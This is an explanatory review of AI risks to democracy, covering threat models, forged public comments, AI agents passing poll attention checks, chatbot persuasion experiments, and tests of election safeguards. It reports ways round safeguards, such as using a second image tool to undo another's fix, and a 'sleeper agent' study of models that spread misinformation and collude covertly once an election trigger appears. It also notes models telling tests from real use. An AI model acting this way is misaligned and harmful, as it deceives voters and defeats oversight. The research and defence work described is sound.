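# Demonstrating AI risks to democracy, projecting them to future systems, and reducing them

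## What a risk demonstration must show

On the Tuesday night before Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025, a Facebook account named RTÉ News AI posted a fake national news bulletin in which an AI-generated Catherine Connolly, the front-runner, withdrew from the race. The video stayed up for almost 12 hours and drew nearly 30,000 views, according to The Irish Times' *Meta removes AI video purporting to show Catherine Connolly quitting presidential race* (2025).

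A risk demonstration is a working test or staged example showing that an AI system can carry out a step towards a specified harm. The Irish video was misuse, not a demonstration, because whoever made it was not running a test. To demonstrate the same danger, researchers could ask a public AI tool for fake election material and record whether it complied. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, made requests like this to popular chatbots in 2026, as Ahmed describes in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026).

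Researchers specify the harm in a threat model, which states who would cause it, by what means, against which target and with what result. In one threat model for the Irish video, an opponent of Connolly uses a video generator and a fake broadcaster's account to convince her supporters that she has withdrawn, so that enough of them stay at home to change the winner. The video also fits a threat model in which voters stop believing genuine bulletins. Nate Persily, who co-directs an AI initiative at Stanford's law school, considers lost trust the greater danger. He told Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, that his bigger worry is bad actors dismissing real footage as fake. What researchers measure depends on the threat model they choose. For the turnout version, they would look for people who stayed at home because of the video. For the trust version,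 they could show people authentic footage and see how many reject it.

### Where the call for demonstrations came from

Concern about this kind of misuse is older than ChatGPT. In October 2021, researchers from OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University brought together 30 experts to discuss how large language models (LLMs) might aid influence operations, which are organised and usually concealed efforts to change what a population believes or does. LLMs are AI systems trained on text that produce and respond to language. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) developed the workshop's ideas into a list of threats and countermeasures in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, and called their task "inherently speculative".

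Apart Research, which runs short research competitions on AI safety, explicitly called for working demonstrations in its AI and democracy sprint, held online and at nine sites from 3 to 5 May 2024. The organisers thought that surprisingly little work showed concrete risks from AI to democracy, given how many of the largest potential risks involve democratic institutions. They asked teams of up to five people to demonstrate a danger, extrapolate it into the late 2020s and propose ways to reduce it. The results were meant for decision-makers and for researchers who design tests of dangerous AI capabilities. About 153 people signed up, and teams submitted 23 entries, including forged comments to government agencies and chatbots with hidden election-time behaviour. Because a working attack tool can itself do damage, the organisers applied a responsible disclosure policy.

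A weekend is long enough to build a demonstration but rather short for working out what it implies about AI several years later. The late 2020s are close, and projections now extend towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans.

### What AI could damage

Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, sort the possible effects into epistemic ones, which concern what citizens know, material ones, which concern the machinery of elections and government, and foundational ones, which concern principles such as accountability. Five needs of a democracy run through these groups:

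- Informed choice: voters need accurate information about candidates, policies and voting rules. Summerfield and colleagues cite a test in which leading models of the time gave inaccurate answers to over half of a set of practical questions about taking part in US elections.
- Honest voting: eligible people must be able to register and vote, and officials must count the votes correctly. American activists already use a tool called EagleAI to challenge voter registrations in bulk, often on thin evidence.
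- Open debate: citizens must be able to argue in public without abuse driving them out, and with some idea of whether they are talking to a person.
- Consultation that reflects real citizens: governments ask for the public's views between elections too. George and Klaus (2026), in *AI and Democracy*, treat citizen deliberation and input as one of four areas where AI meets democracy, beside elections, government services and social cohesion. Forged submissions would have officials answering to a public that does not exist.
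- The power to remove rulers: voters can dismiss a government only if they can tell who is responsible for its decisions, and only if the government has to leave when it loses. Summerfield and colleagues worry that AI could blur responsibility and help leaders centralise power.

AI can also serve these needs. In one experiment that Summerfield and colleagues describe, an LLM suggested politer wordings to Americans arguing about gun control. Participants accepted about two thirds of the suggestions, and the conversations improved. A government deciding whether to restrict a tool therefore needs evidence of its benefits as well as a demonstration of its harms.

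### From capability to harm

Goldstein and colleagues divided an AI-assisted influence operation into four stages. Somebody builds a capable model, the propagandists get access to it, they distribute what it produces, and the audience's beliefs change. A changed belief still leaves open what the person will do, so a full chain has to run further:

1. Capability: the AI can do the task.
2. Deployment: someone uses it for that purpose.
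3. Receipt: people in the target population get the message.
4. Acceptance: they believe it, or change their view because of it.
5. Action: they vote differently, stay at home, protest or donate.
6. Outcome: enough of them act to change a result.

The distinction between receiving a political message and accepting it comes from the political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A voter must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. This step is easy to overlook in a laboratory, where the researcher shows the message to every participant.

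In the Irish case, the evidence is stronger for some links in the chain than for others. The video existed and someone posted it, which establishes capability and deployment. It was also well made. Alan Smeaton, a computing professor who examined it for the BBC's *'Disgraceful' deep-fake AI video condemned by presidential candidate*, could point only to "minuscule clues" that it was fake, such as slightly exaggerated lip movements. The evidence for receipt is the view count, which may include some people more than once and excludes views of any copies elsewhere.

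Acceptance is much harder to judge, since a view count doesn't show whether people believed the video. It ended with the claim that the election was cancelled and that Connolly's rival, Heather Humphreys, had won automatically, which Smeaton thought would make most people suspicious. Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Presidential Election Study Gives Insights on Voter and Non-Voter Motivations and Experiences* (2026) provides a little indirect evidence about action. The commission, which runs Irish elections, surveyed 1,312 people three times, before and after the vote. Non-voters most often said they had been away from home (24%) or had not known whom to vote for (20%), and a false report about a candidate was not among the five most common reasons. But they were choosing from a ready-made list, so this is weak evidence either way.

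The link to the outcome is the clearest. International IDEA's *Presidential Election, 24 October 2025* reports that Connolly won 63% of first-preference votes and Humphreys 29%. At the turnout implied by the same figures, Connolly led by roughly 490,000 votes. Even if each of the 30,000 views had lost Connolly a vote, the loss would have been small beside that lead. The same video with the same view count would be far more worrying in a contest decided by a few thousand votes.

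Some threat models skip links. For example, activists might use AI to file a mass of voter challenges just before a deadline so that officials run out of time to review them. Receipt here means that officials receive the challenges, and the acceptance link doesn't apply because the tactic can work even if nobody believes them. The six links fit persuasion and deception best, and each new threat model should be checked to see which ones apply.

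### Why an early link does not prove a later one

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) provides numbers for both of Zaller's steps. It first reports a survey experiment, a randomised test in which participants receive a message or conversation inside a questionnaire. A chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower, in-state tuition fees at state colleges. Five weeks later, support for the policy was about five percentage points higher (for example, 45% rather than 40%) among those who had talked with the chatbot than in a comparison group. This difference is the persuasion effect, which does not by itself show what share of voters a campaign would win over.

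Chen and colleagues then tried to find people willing to talk to a chatbot outside a survey. They bought advertisements from Meta offering a dollar for a conversation. The advertisement appeared to 8,253 users, and 73 of them held a conversation in which they made at least two statements. Reach, the share of the target population that actually receives the message, was therefore below 1%. The expected number of people moved is a product:

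people moved = people targeted × reach × persuasion effect

8,253 × 0.0088 × 0.05 ≈ 4

So the campaigner persuades about one person in 2,300 instead of one in twenty, using the same chatbot. Even this is probably an overestimate, because the calculation assumes that Meta's users are as persuadable as paid survey participants, and Chen and colleagues found the survey participants more willing to engage. The calculation also counts changed opinions, not votes. When Chen and colleagues convert such figures into votes, they count each person who changes their mind about a policy as a vote gained, although many people vote for candidates they disagree with on an issue such as tuition fees.

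A careless measure can mislead even when a study tests only one link. OpenAI rated the political persuasion risk of its o1 model largely on how persuasive human raters found its messages. Chen and colleagues object that such ratings rarely track how much messages change attitudes. A demonstration of acceptance has to measure people's opinions before and after they see a message, or compare the opinions of people who saw it with those of people who did not.

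### Compared with what?

An AI system could complete all six links and still add little to the danger if people could already do the same thing without it. In the survey experiments, films of people making the case persuaded participants about as well as the chatbot did. Without that comparison, the chatbot's result would have looked much more alarming.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call the difference marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what existing technologies allow. They studied models that anyone can download and found existing research insufficient to establish how much risk these add. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method, which apply to elections with little change. Researchers state the threat model, then describe the risk and the defences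 that exist without the AI. Next, they give evidence of the added risk, assess how hard it would be to defend against, and state their uncertainties and assumptions.

Ireland had both an existing risk and existing defences. During the same campaign, social media users urged people to spoil their ballots, some with baseless claims that the election was rigged. Some posts used generative AI, but the message hardly depended on it. Voters spoiled an unprecedented 213,738 ballots, which International IDEA attributes to the online campaign. The commission's survey gives reason for caution about this explanation, since 45% of those who spoiled their vote said they disliked all the candidates and 27% thought the selection process unfair. As for defences, the commission's head, Art O'Leary, told a parliamentary committee that his staff caught the Connolly video within minutes, according to RTÉ's *Tackling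 AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*. The video stayed online until the next day, so removing it was evidently harder than detecting it.

The comparison should cover cost as well as quality. Goldstein and colleagues expected LLMs to make propaganda cheaper, which could draw in groups that could not previously afford it. If they are right, a chatbot that persuades no better than a human volunteer could still raise the total risk, because far more people could use one. Whether it does depends on which part of an operation costs the most. AI changes a good deal if the main cost was writing the messages, but in Chen and colleagues' trial the hard part was getting anyone to start a conversation.

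### Kinds of evidence

No single method covers the whole chain, and researchers draw on six kinds of evidence.

- Staged demonstrations test capability, and whether safeguards (measures meant to stop an AI system from being used for harm) hold up. A success proves more than a failure does. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warn that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed.
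- Survey experiments test acceptance. They cannot test receipt, because the researcher delivers the message.
- Field experiments, which are randomised tests in ordinary or near-ordinary conditions of use, can test receipt and acceptance together. They can also test action where researchers can observe it, for instance through turnout records.
- Simulations, in which software agents stand in for people or researchers combine measured costs and effects, explore how the links from deployment to outcome might fit together. The answer is only as good as the assumptions.
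- The election record documents deployment, sometimes receipt, and always the final result, but seldom what caused it. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reported more than 200 AI-made commercials in the US midterm campaign while their effect on the vote was still unknown.
- Theory tests no link directly. It can show which links a threat model depends on and whether its steps are consistent, and for AI systems that nobody has built yet, it has to supply the assumptions that carry present measurements forward.

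## Staged demonstrations and tests of safeguards

### Forged comments to government

US federal agencies generally have to publish a draft of a new rule and invite comments before adopting it, and anyone can comment through a web form. In October 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, tested whether a machine could comment too. He trained an early language model to write comments and had a program submit them to a consultation on Idaho's plans for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (Weiss, 2019) reports that the program submitted 1,001 comments in four days, 55% of all those the consultation received. Weiss then showed some of these comments to 108 people who had practised on easier examples. They classified the machine's comments correctly 49.6% of the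 time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

Weiss's test covers more of the chain than most demonstrations do, because he actually submitted the comments and the government's website accepted them. He then withdrew them, so nobody knows whether officials would have given them any weight.

Forgery on this scale did not need AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and received more than 22 million comments. *Fake Comments* (New York Attorney General, 2021) found that nearly 18 million were fake. The people behind them relied largely on templates, so analysts could find many of the fakes by searching for repeated wording. A language model can word every comment differently, which removes this clue.

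At Apart Research's 2024 sprint, a team returned to the idea with a newer model and put a price on it. Patterson, Dolan and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Advocates*, chose a proposed rule on student debt relief that had drawn 26,942 comments. They used Llama 3, a model that anyone can download, to write comments from invented people on both sides of the issue. Each took about six seconds. Companies that run such models charge by the token, a fragment of a word, and the average human comment came to about 185 tokens. Matching every real comment with a fake one would therefore cost:

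26,942 comments × 185 tokens × $2.75 per million tokens ≈ $14

The team also estimated that matching the number of comments people posted on federal rules in 2023, about 3.8 million, would cost less than $1,600. At their own rate it should be over $1,900, and they seem to have multiplied by words instead of tokens. A very small pressure group could afford either amount.

The team then asked people to judge the comments in a survey, which 60 people started and 38 finished. Participants played the part of policymakers, knew that some comments might come from an AI, and scored each one from 1 (certainly human) to 7 (certainly AI), with 4 meaning that it could be either. Human comments averaged 3.62 and AI comments 4.3. Patterson and colleagues fairly conclude that people struggled to tell the two apart, since both averages are close to 4. But the team's summary overstates the result by calling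 the comments "indistinguishable". The difference between the averages is statistically significant, meaning that a gap this large would turn up less than one time in twenty if the judges had no ability to tell the comments apart.

The judges also rated how much each comment would affect their decision, again out of 7. The human comments scored 2.82 and the AI comments 2.32, a difference that could easily be chance in such a small group. The team had randomly assigned some judges to see only human comments and others to see a mixture, and those who saw the mixture rated the human comments as less influential. This gap could also be chance, but the comparison would be worth repeating with more people. If the gap is real, forged comments do harm even when they persuade nobody, because they make officials suspicious of genuine citizens.

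The team built a second tool that wrote longer submissions on an organisation's letterhead. They chose this format because earlier research had found that officials are more likely to consider such documents and change a rule in response. The judges never saw these letters, so this part of the project shows only that the tool could produce them. An agency could also check a suspicious letter by calling the organisation, whereas it would be harder to check a comment from an invented person in a small town.

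AI tools have since played a part in a real consultation. In 2025 the South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution around Los Angeles, considered rules to move homes away from gas furnaces and water heaters. The Los Angeles Times reported in February 2026 that more than 20,000 comments against the rules came through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-powered advocacy campaigns. When the agency's staff contacted a few of the supposed senders, some said they knew nothing about the message. The board rejected the rules. The agency received the comments, and they may have influenced the vote, but board members had also heard from industry and from residents worried about costs, so the vote alone doesn't show what the comments contributed.

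### AI respondents in opinion polls

Governments and parties also learn what the public wants from polls. Many pollsters now recruit from online panels, whose members earn a small payment for each survey. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), the political scientist Sean Westwood describes building an AI agent that could pass as a panel member. He gave it an invented identity and a memory of its earlier answers so that it stayed consistent. The agent passed 99.8% of the standard attention checks, which pollsters use to catch bots and careless participants. It also avoided detection on questions so hard that a correct answer suggests the respondent is a bot.

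Westwood then took seven national polls from the end of the 2024 presidential campaign and calculated how many fake answers would have changed the apparent leader. Between 10 and 52 would have been enough, at about five cents each. He did not insert any into the polls.

These numbers sound tiny, but they mostly reflect how close the race was. If all the fake respondents back the candidate who is behind, the sum is simple:

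fake answers needed > lead × number of real respondents

With a lead of one percentage point among 1,500 people, the leader is ahead by 15 respondents, so 16 fakes reverse the order. Sixteen bribed humans would do the same. With a lead of ten points it takes 151 fakes, which would make up about 9% of the enlarged sample, and a pollster would have a better chance of noticing. A one-point lead in a poll of this size is also well within the ordinary margin of error, so a careful reader should not have trusted it in the first place. (Weighting complicates the sum. Pollsters count some answers more heavily to make their sample resemble the population, so a fake member of a group that the panel lacks could count as several people.)

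The high pass rate measures what AI agents can do and leaves open how many are answering surveys now. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that Westwood overstates his case and treats distinct risks as one. The journal that published his paper rejected their reply. One of the five works for Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants, and another used to advise it. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data* describes a study with similar ties to Prolific, which found that chatbots were not yet infiltrating the data to any worrying extent. Natalia Pinzón, who studies the quality of online survey data and was not involved in the study, called it "rigorous" but added that organised fraud by humans is a broader problem.

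Other evidence fits that view. The psychologist Leib Litman found social networks where people trade advice on getting into paid surveys, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. Many of the respondents who looked like bots were people abroad with poor English. Some real participants may also be passing their questions to a chatbot. In a pilot study described in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research*, 45% of Prolific participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. This only hints at AI use, since people also paste their own notes.

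For now, Westwood's result is best read as a warning that pollsters can no longer rely on the checks to be sure a coherent answer came from a human. Research on AI persuasion has the same weakness, because many survey experiments recruit from panels of this kind. Random assignment gives some protection, because agents that ignored the persuasive message would appear in both groups and make the measured effect smaller. But Westwood's agent could also guess what a researcher hoped to find and answer accordingly, which could produce an effect where none exists.

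### Demonstrations for lawmakers

Some demonstrations are meant more to inform decision-makers than to produce new findings. The software engineers Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara founded the nonprofit CivAI after ChatGPT appeared. It shows officials what AI tools can do, often using the officials themselves as examples. California Assemblyman Josh Lowenthal let CivAI copy his face and voice for an event in Sacramento in May 2025. He called the copies "strikingly accurate", according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. The audience of legislative staff also saw simulated phishing emails and false news stories about polling stations closing because of threats.

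A version for the public, CivAI's *Voter Turnout Manipulation Using AI*, focuses on the polling-station threat model. A visitor picks a city and one of a few false scenarios, and the software writes a social media post that might keep local people at home. CivAI estimates that a person would need ten minutes to research and write such a post, while AI does it in a fraction of a second for less than a cent. This is good evidence that AI makes these posts faster and cheaper to write. The demonstration doesn't address who would see them, and an account with no local followers would probably reach few voters however well written its posts were. CivAI itself thinks AI probably had little effect on the outcome of the 2024 election.

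The voice-cloning demonstration has a real counterpart. Before the New Hampshire primary in January 2024, a political operative commissioned robocalls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice urged people not to vote. The audio reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to make, according to the Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024). So someone with modest means has already carried out the first two links of this threat model.

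Other groups use the same approach. In her slides on *Artificial Intelligence and Elections*, Liz Howard of the Brennan Center showed two California legislative committees a deepfake of Adrian Fontes, Arizona's secretary of state. Election offices also use similar fakes in tabletop exercises, where staff practice responding to an invented crisis. Michael Moore, the security chief in Fontes's office, passed CivAI's demonstration on to election officials in all 15 of Arizona's counties.

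There is some weak evidence that these events change minds. Lowenthal called CivAI's presentation "a wake-up call for policymakers", and Moore told Pluribus News that more people now say they "really get it". But Lowenthal came from the technology industry, sat on the committee that handles privacy and volunteered to appear, so he may already have been worried. CivAI has also given more than 100 briefings to civil society groups and government bodies, though that count doesn't show whether the briefings changed anyone's views. To measure the effect, CivAI could brief half of a group of legislative staff immediately and the other half a month later, and in between ask everyone what they think AI can do and how urgent they consider the problem.

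An effect on laws would be harder to establish, because legislators had also heard about the Biden robocall, read the news about ChatGPT and watched other states act. Montana became the 25th state with a law on election deepfakes in the same month as the Sacramento event. CivAI also does not promote particular policies, so there is no specific bill to track before and after a briefing.

*The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two survey experiments in which some participants read a warning about deepfakes before watching political videos. The warning did not make them better at spotting manipulation, and it made them more likely to think that genuine videos were fake. A live demonstration gives people much more information than a short warning and might work better. Still, an organisation that shows fakes to the public should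 check whether its audience gets better at telling fake videos from genuine ones or only becomes more suspicious.

### Chatbots and election conspiracy theories

Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested whether popular AI tools endorsed false claims about elections, would make fake evidence for such claims, and could recognise the fakes afterwards.

For the first test, the researchers posed as people sympathetic to conspiracy theories, drawing on the biographies and social media posts of real election deniers. They asked six chatbots about rigged voting machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens. All six rejected every theory, even under repeated pressure. Lawrence Norden, one of the study's co-authors, describes the results in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*. He had expected worse, because chatbots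 tend to flatter users and to give way when a user insists. The chatbots did praise the users' patriotism and sympathise with their suspicions, but they then explained why the theory was false.

The details were less reliable. Half of the responses contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, and about a third had a factual error. Ahmed reports that in one case Anthropic's Claude correctly explained why nobody could rig an election by bribing a single worker, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the broken links led to pages that the federal government had taken down. Small errors matter because a suspicious user who catches one has a reason to reject the whole answer. Because the researchers played the users themselves, *Does AI Fight or Fuel Election Disinformation?* shows what chatbots answer but not whether real believers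 would change their minds.

The theories were also old, and journalists and courts had examined them many times, so the models had plenty of accurate text to learn from. Norden thinks this matters less than it seems, since each election brings new versions of the same few stories. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American public broadcaster NPR, gives him some support. It used 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had pushed, all of which first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did surprisingly well, although some of the AI summaries above search results were less reliable.

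A few months is still a long time in an election campaign. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The Brennan Center's first test left out claims of this kind, which are new, concern one person, and have few rebuttals for a model to find.

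Voters also ask chatbots routine questions, such as where to vote and what identification to bring, and a wrong answer could keep someone from voting. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies disinformation and extremism, built its test in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) around such questions. The researchers asked each of six models 15 ordinary voter questions, plus five more for each state about disputed claims, and compared answers in English and Spanish. This design is closer to how most people use a chatbot before an election than questions from a determined conspiracy theorist are.

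### Fake evidence from public AI tools

In its second test, the Brennan Center tried to get AI tools to make false evidence. Chatbots gave general advice on making content convincing, but when the researchers asked for a large batch of instructions that other tools could turn into fake evidence, most refused on the grounds that this would spread disinformation. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote the instructions. Its response noted that some of the material could cause civil unrest, but that Grok's rules did not list election disinformation as a disallowed activity. In a later run, it complied without giving this reason.

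Every image, video or audio tool in the study then produced at least some convincing fakes. Ahmed describes a picture of someone cramming mail ballots into a drop box, a federal memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and an invented raid on a voter registration event. Some tools added persuasive details that the researchers had not asked for, such as government seals. Norden and Harris (2026) conclude in *The Second AI Election* that people can easily get around popular models' election safeguards.

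Many of the safeguards worked only partly. Runway, a video and image generator, made a scene of someone tampering with mail ballots but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters without disclosing the change. Google's Gemini changed them back on request. One version of ChatGPT would make a government memo only with a label saying it was fictional, but a faster version of the same product removed the label. In both cases, a second tool without the safeguard undid its effect. Testing each tool separately would show two partial successes but miss that the tools together produced a complete fake.

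"Every tool" means that each tool produced convincing material at least some of the time, and a patient user needs only one success. But the finding doesn't include how often the tools refuse, so it can't show whether they are improving. An older test, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories*, does give a rate. In 2024, researchers gave 40 written requests to popular image generators, which produced election disinformation in 41% of cases. The two studies used different requests and different tools, so comparing them doesn't reveal a trend. Finding one requires repeating the same requests on the same products.

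The Brennan Center tested six image generators in October 2026. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports real safety improvements at only one company, OpenAI, whose ChatGPT now answered requests for fake evidence of fraud with obvious cartoons. According to Ahmed, two tools had become more permissive. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. The title is a bit strong, since only two of the six tools became more permissive and one became stricter. The results do show how quickly a finding about safeguards can go out of date, in either direction, because companies change their products without notice.

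The added danger is also smaller than the images make it seem. Anyone with photo-editing software could already forge a memo, and a genuine picture with a false caption can mislead without any forgery. AI tools make forgery faster and remove the need for skill. A fair comparison would time an ordinary person making the same memo with and without AI, then show both versions to voters.

For the third test, the researchers gave the fakes back to chatbots and asked whether they were authentic. Most chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated. Some gave a picture a false history, linking it to an event or crediting it to a real photographer. This failure is in some ways more serious than the second, because a voter who doubts a fake and asks a chatbot about it may come to accept it as real. Researchers have yet to measure how many voters check pictures this way and how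 much they trust the answers.

A California law in force since August 2026 requires AI companies to attach provenance data, which records where a file came from and whether AI made or altered it. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) found in a follow-up test that most chatbots do not look for this data, which seems to be why they are bad at identifying AI images. Norden told Hendrix that Gemini was the exception. It read the data, identified AI images more accurately and warned that missing data did not prove a picture genuine. Google therefore improved its help for users who ask about a picture, though it became worse at warning people who only see it.

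### Hidden behaviour and detectors that work both ways

The Brennan Center's test could show only how the tools behaved on the days it was run. *Unleashing Sleeper Agents* (2024), a sprint entry by Nora Petrova and Jord Nguyen, explores behavior that such a test might miss. A sleeper agent is a model trained to act normally until it meets a trigger, which in this project was an approaching election. The model then spread misinformation, covertly cooperated with other copies of itself in debates, and used what people had revealed about themselves to try to scam them. The people in these conversations were simulated.

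The project shows that someone who controls a model's training can hide election-time behaviour in it, but not that any public chatbot contains such behaviour. Such an attack would require an insider, a hostile developer or a tampered model that many people download. Still, if someone has built a model to change its behaviour in November, a clean test result in April is weak evidence of how it will behave then.

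Another entry, *Jekyll and HAIde* (2024) by Mayowa Osibodu, presents a program that finds the false claims in a text and can then write either a correction or a reply that makes the misinformation worse. A model has to identify the false part of a message to do either job well. The title makes the stronger claim that a model gets more effective at spreading misinformation as it gets better at identifying it. Testing this would require measuring both abilities in several models of differing skill. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, who commented on the entries for Apart, suggested finding out, as a next step, how much effect the tool would have on people's social media posts.

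### Responsible disclosure

That suggestion faces a problem common to all this research, which is that measuring a real effect could mean causing real harm. Researchers manage part of the problem through responsible disclosure, a practice from computer security. Someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and allows time for a repair, often 90 days, before publishing. They then explain the flaw well enough for others to judge the danger but leave out whatever would mainly help an attacker.

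The practice suits AI tools fairly well, because a company is responsible for each one and can change it quickly. The Brennan Center, however, contacted the major AI companies on the day it released its August study, so they had no advance notice. This seems defensible, because anyone could discover the same weakness by asking a chatbot for a fake, and voters had an interest in knowing about it before November. Norden found the companies receptive, and by October OpenAI had closed the gap between the two versions of ChatGPT. The timing suggests that the study prompted the change, though OpenAI may have already planned it.

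The public comment system is vulnerable because anyone can write to the government without proving who they are, but that openness is also its purpose. Patterson and colleagues recommend better verification, but warn against biometric checks and against rules that would shut out people without connections. Fixing the system could take an agency years, and researchers can hardly keep quiet for that long, so the remaining choice is how much detail to release. The team published its prompts and linked to its code and a working prototype, even though the sprint had a disclosure policy. That let others check the work, but the team could have made the same case to policymakers with the cost estimates and the survey, without releasing the tool. CivAI is more restrictive, since visitors to its website can choose only from its own scenarios.

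Releasing a fake during an election to measure how many voters it keeps at home would be unacceptable under any disclosure policy. Weiss came closest to a real attack, but he withdrew his comments before anyone could act on them. The Brennan Center kept its fake memo and fake raid off social media. This restraint is right, but it limits what staged demonstrations can prove. They can show that a harmful step is feasible, and sometimes what it costs, but not how many people a message would reach or how many votes it would change. To learn whether AI changes anyone's opinion, researchers have to work with volunteers who have agreed to let it try to persuade them.

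## Experiments on political persuasion by chatbots

Most of the evidence on AI persuasion comes from survey experiments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, ran one of the largest, with 76,977 participants in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Their procedure is typical:

1. Recruitment: the researchers hire adults through an online panel and turn away anyone who fails a short writing test.
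2. First measurement: each participant rates a political statement from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement).
3. Random assignment: software decides by chance who gets a chatbot with instructions to argue for the statement and who joins a comparison group.
4. Conversation: the participant and the chatbot exchange between two and ten rounds of messages. The average conversation had seven rounds and took nine minutes.
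5. Second measurement: the participant rates the same statement again.
6. Follow-up: some weeks later, the researchers ask some of the participants once more.

The comparison group is necessary because people's answers drift even when nobody argues with them. If both groups start at 50, and the persuaded group ends at 62 while the comparison group ends at 52, the persuasion effect is 10 points, not 12.

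Headlines often confuse points on this scale with percentage points of support. Someone who moves from 30 to 40 still disagrees with the statement, so a campaign could shift the average by ten points without winning many people over. Other researchers measure the share of people who support a policy before and after, which is closer to counting votes.

Participants who quit partway can also distort the result. If a chatbot annoys its opponents into leaving, those who remain will look more persuadable than the whole group was. About 2% to 4% left after assignment, so Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analysis assuming that those who left had not changed their minds, and the main findings held.

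### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg and colleagues report that a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's opinions by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word argument written by the same model.

The chatbots' instructions also mattered. Chatbots told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Two methods that have worked for human persuaders did worse than the simple instruction: moral reframing, which ties a policy to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens at length and exchanges personal experiences. Perhaps people find these methods less convincing from a machine.

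Personalisation made little difference. People have worried about it at least since the publicity around Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy linked to claims of individually targeted messages in the Brexit referendum and the 2016 US election. Some chatbots received the participant's first rating and reasons for it, and others were trained on data that included age, gender and party. Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and no method added more than one point. Personalisation helps only if an argument that works on one person fails on another, and these participants mostly responded to the same arguments.

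This experiment does not settle whether personalisation makes chatbots more persuasive, because all the chatbots could adapt to what people wrote during the conversation. It measured only the value of extra background information, and a chatbot that somebody has used every day for a year has far more information about them than these chatbots had. An earlier experiment by Matz and colleagues did find that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* that some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of personalisation.

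Larger gains came from post-training, which shapes how a model behaves after its initial training on text. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. This model served as a filter: at each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest prediction. Two freely downloadable models changed opinions by 7.3 points without the filter, and the filter added 2.3 points. With it, a model small enough to run on a laptop was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so a group with little money could build a strong persuader without using a big company's product.

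The filter made the companies' own models only about 0.6 points more persuasive. But the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was about 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, a larger difference than the researchers expect from training a model with 100 times the computing power. They attribute the difference to OpenAI's post-training, the details of which are not public. If they are right, a company can make its chatbot considerably more persuasive through an ordinary update, perhaps without intending to.

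Most of these results fit the explanation that people respond to the amount of information they get. Across the eight sets of instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the conditions. The researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims, so something else about a fact-heavy style may also contribute.

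### The cost in accuracy

An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professionals, judged 81% of the chatbots' claims accurate. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%.

The researchers also estimated what a chatbot would do with the most persuasive combination of model, instructions, personalisation and training. It would move people by 15.9 points on average and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at first. It would also make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, of which 30% would be inaccurate. The average chatbot in the experiments made 5.6, of which 16% were inaccurate. In inaccurate claims per conversation, this is:

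average chatbot: 5.6 × 0.16 ≈ 1

most persuasive chatbot: 22.5 × 0.30 ≈ 7

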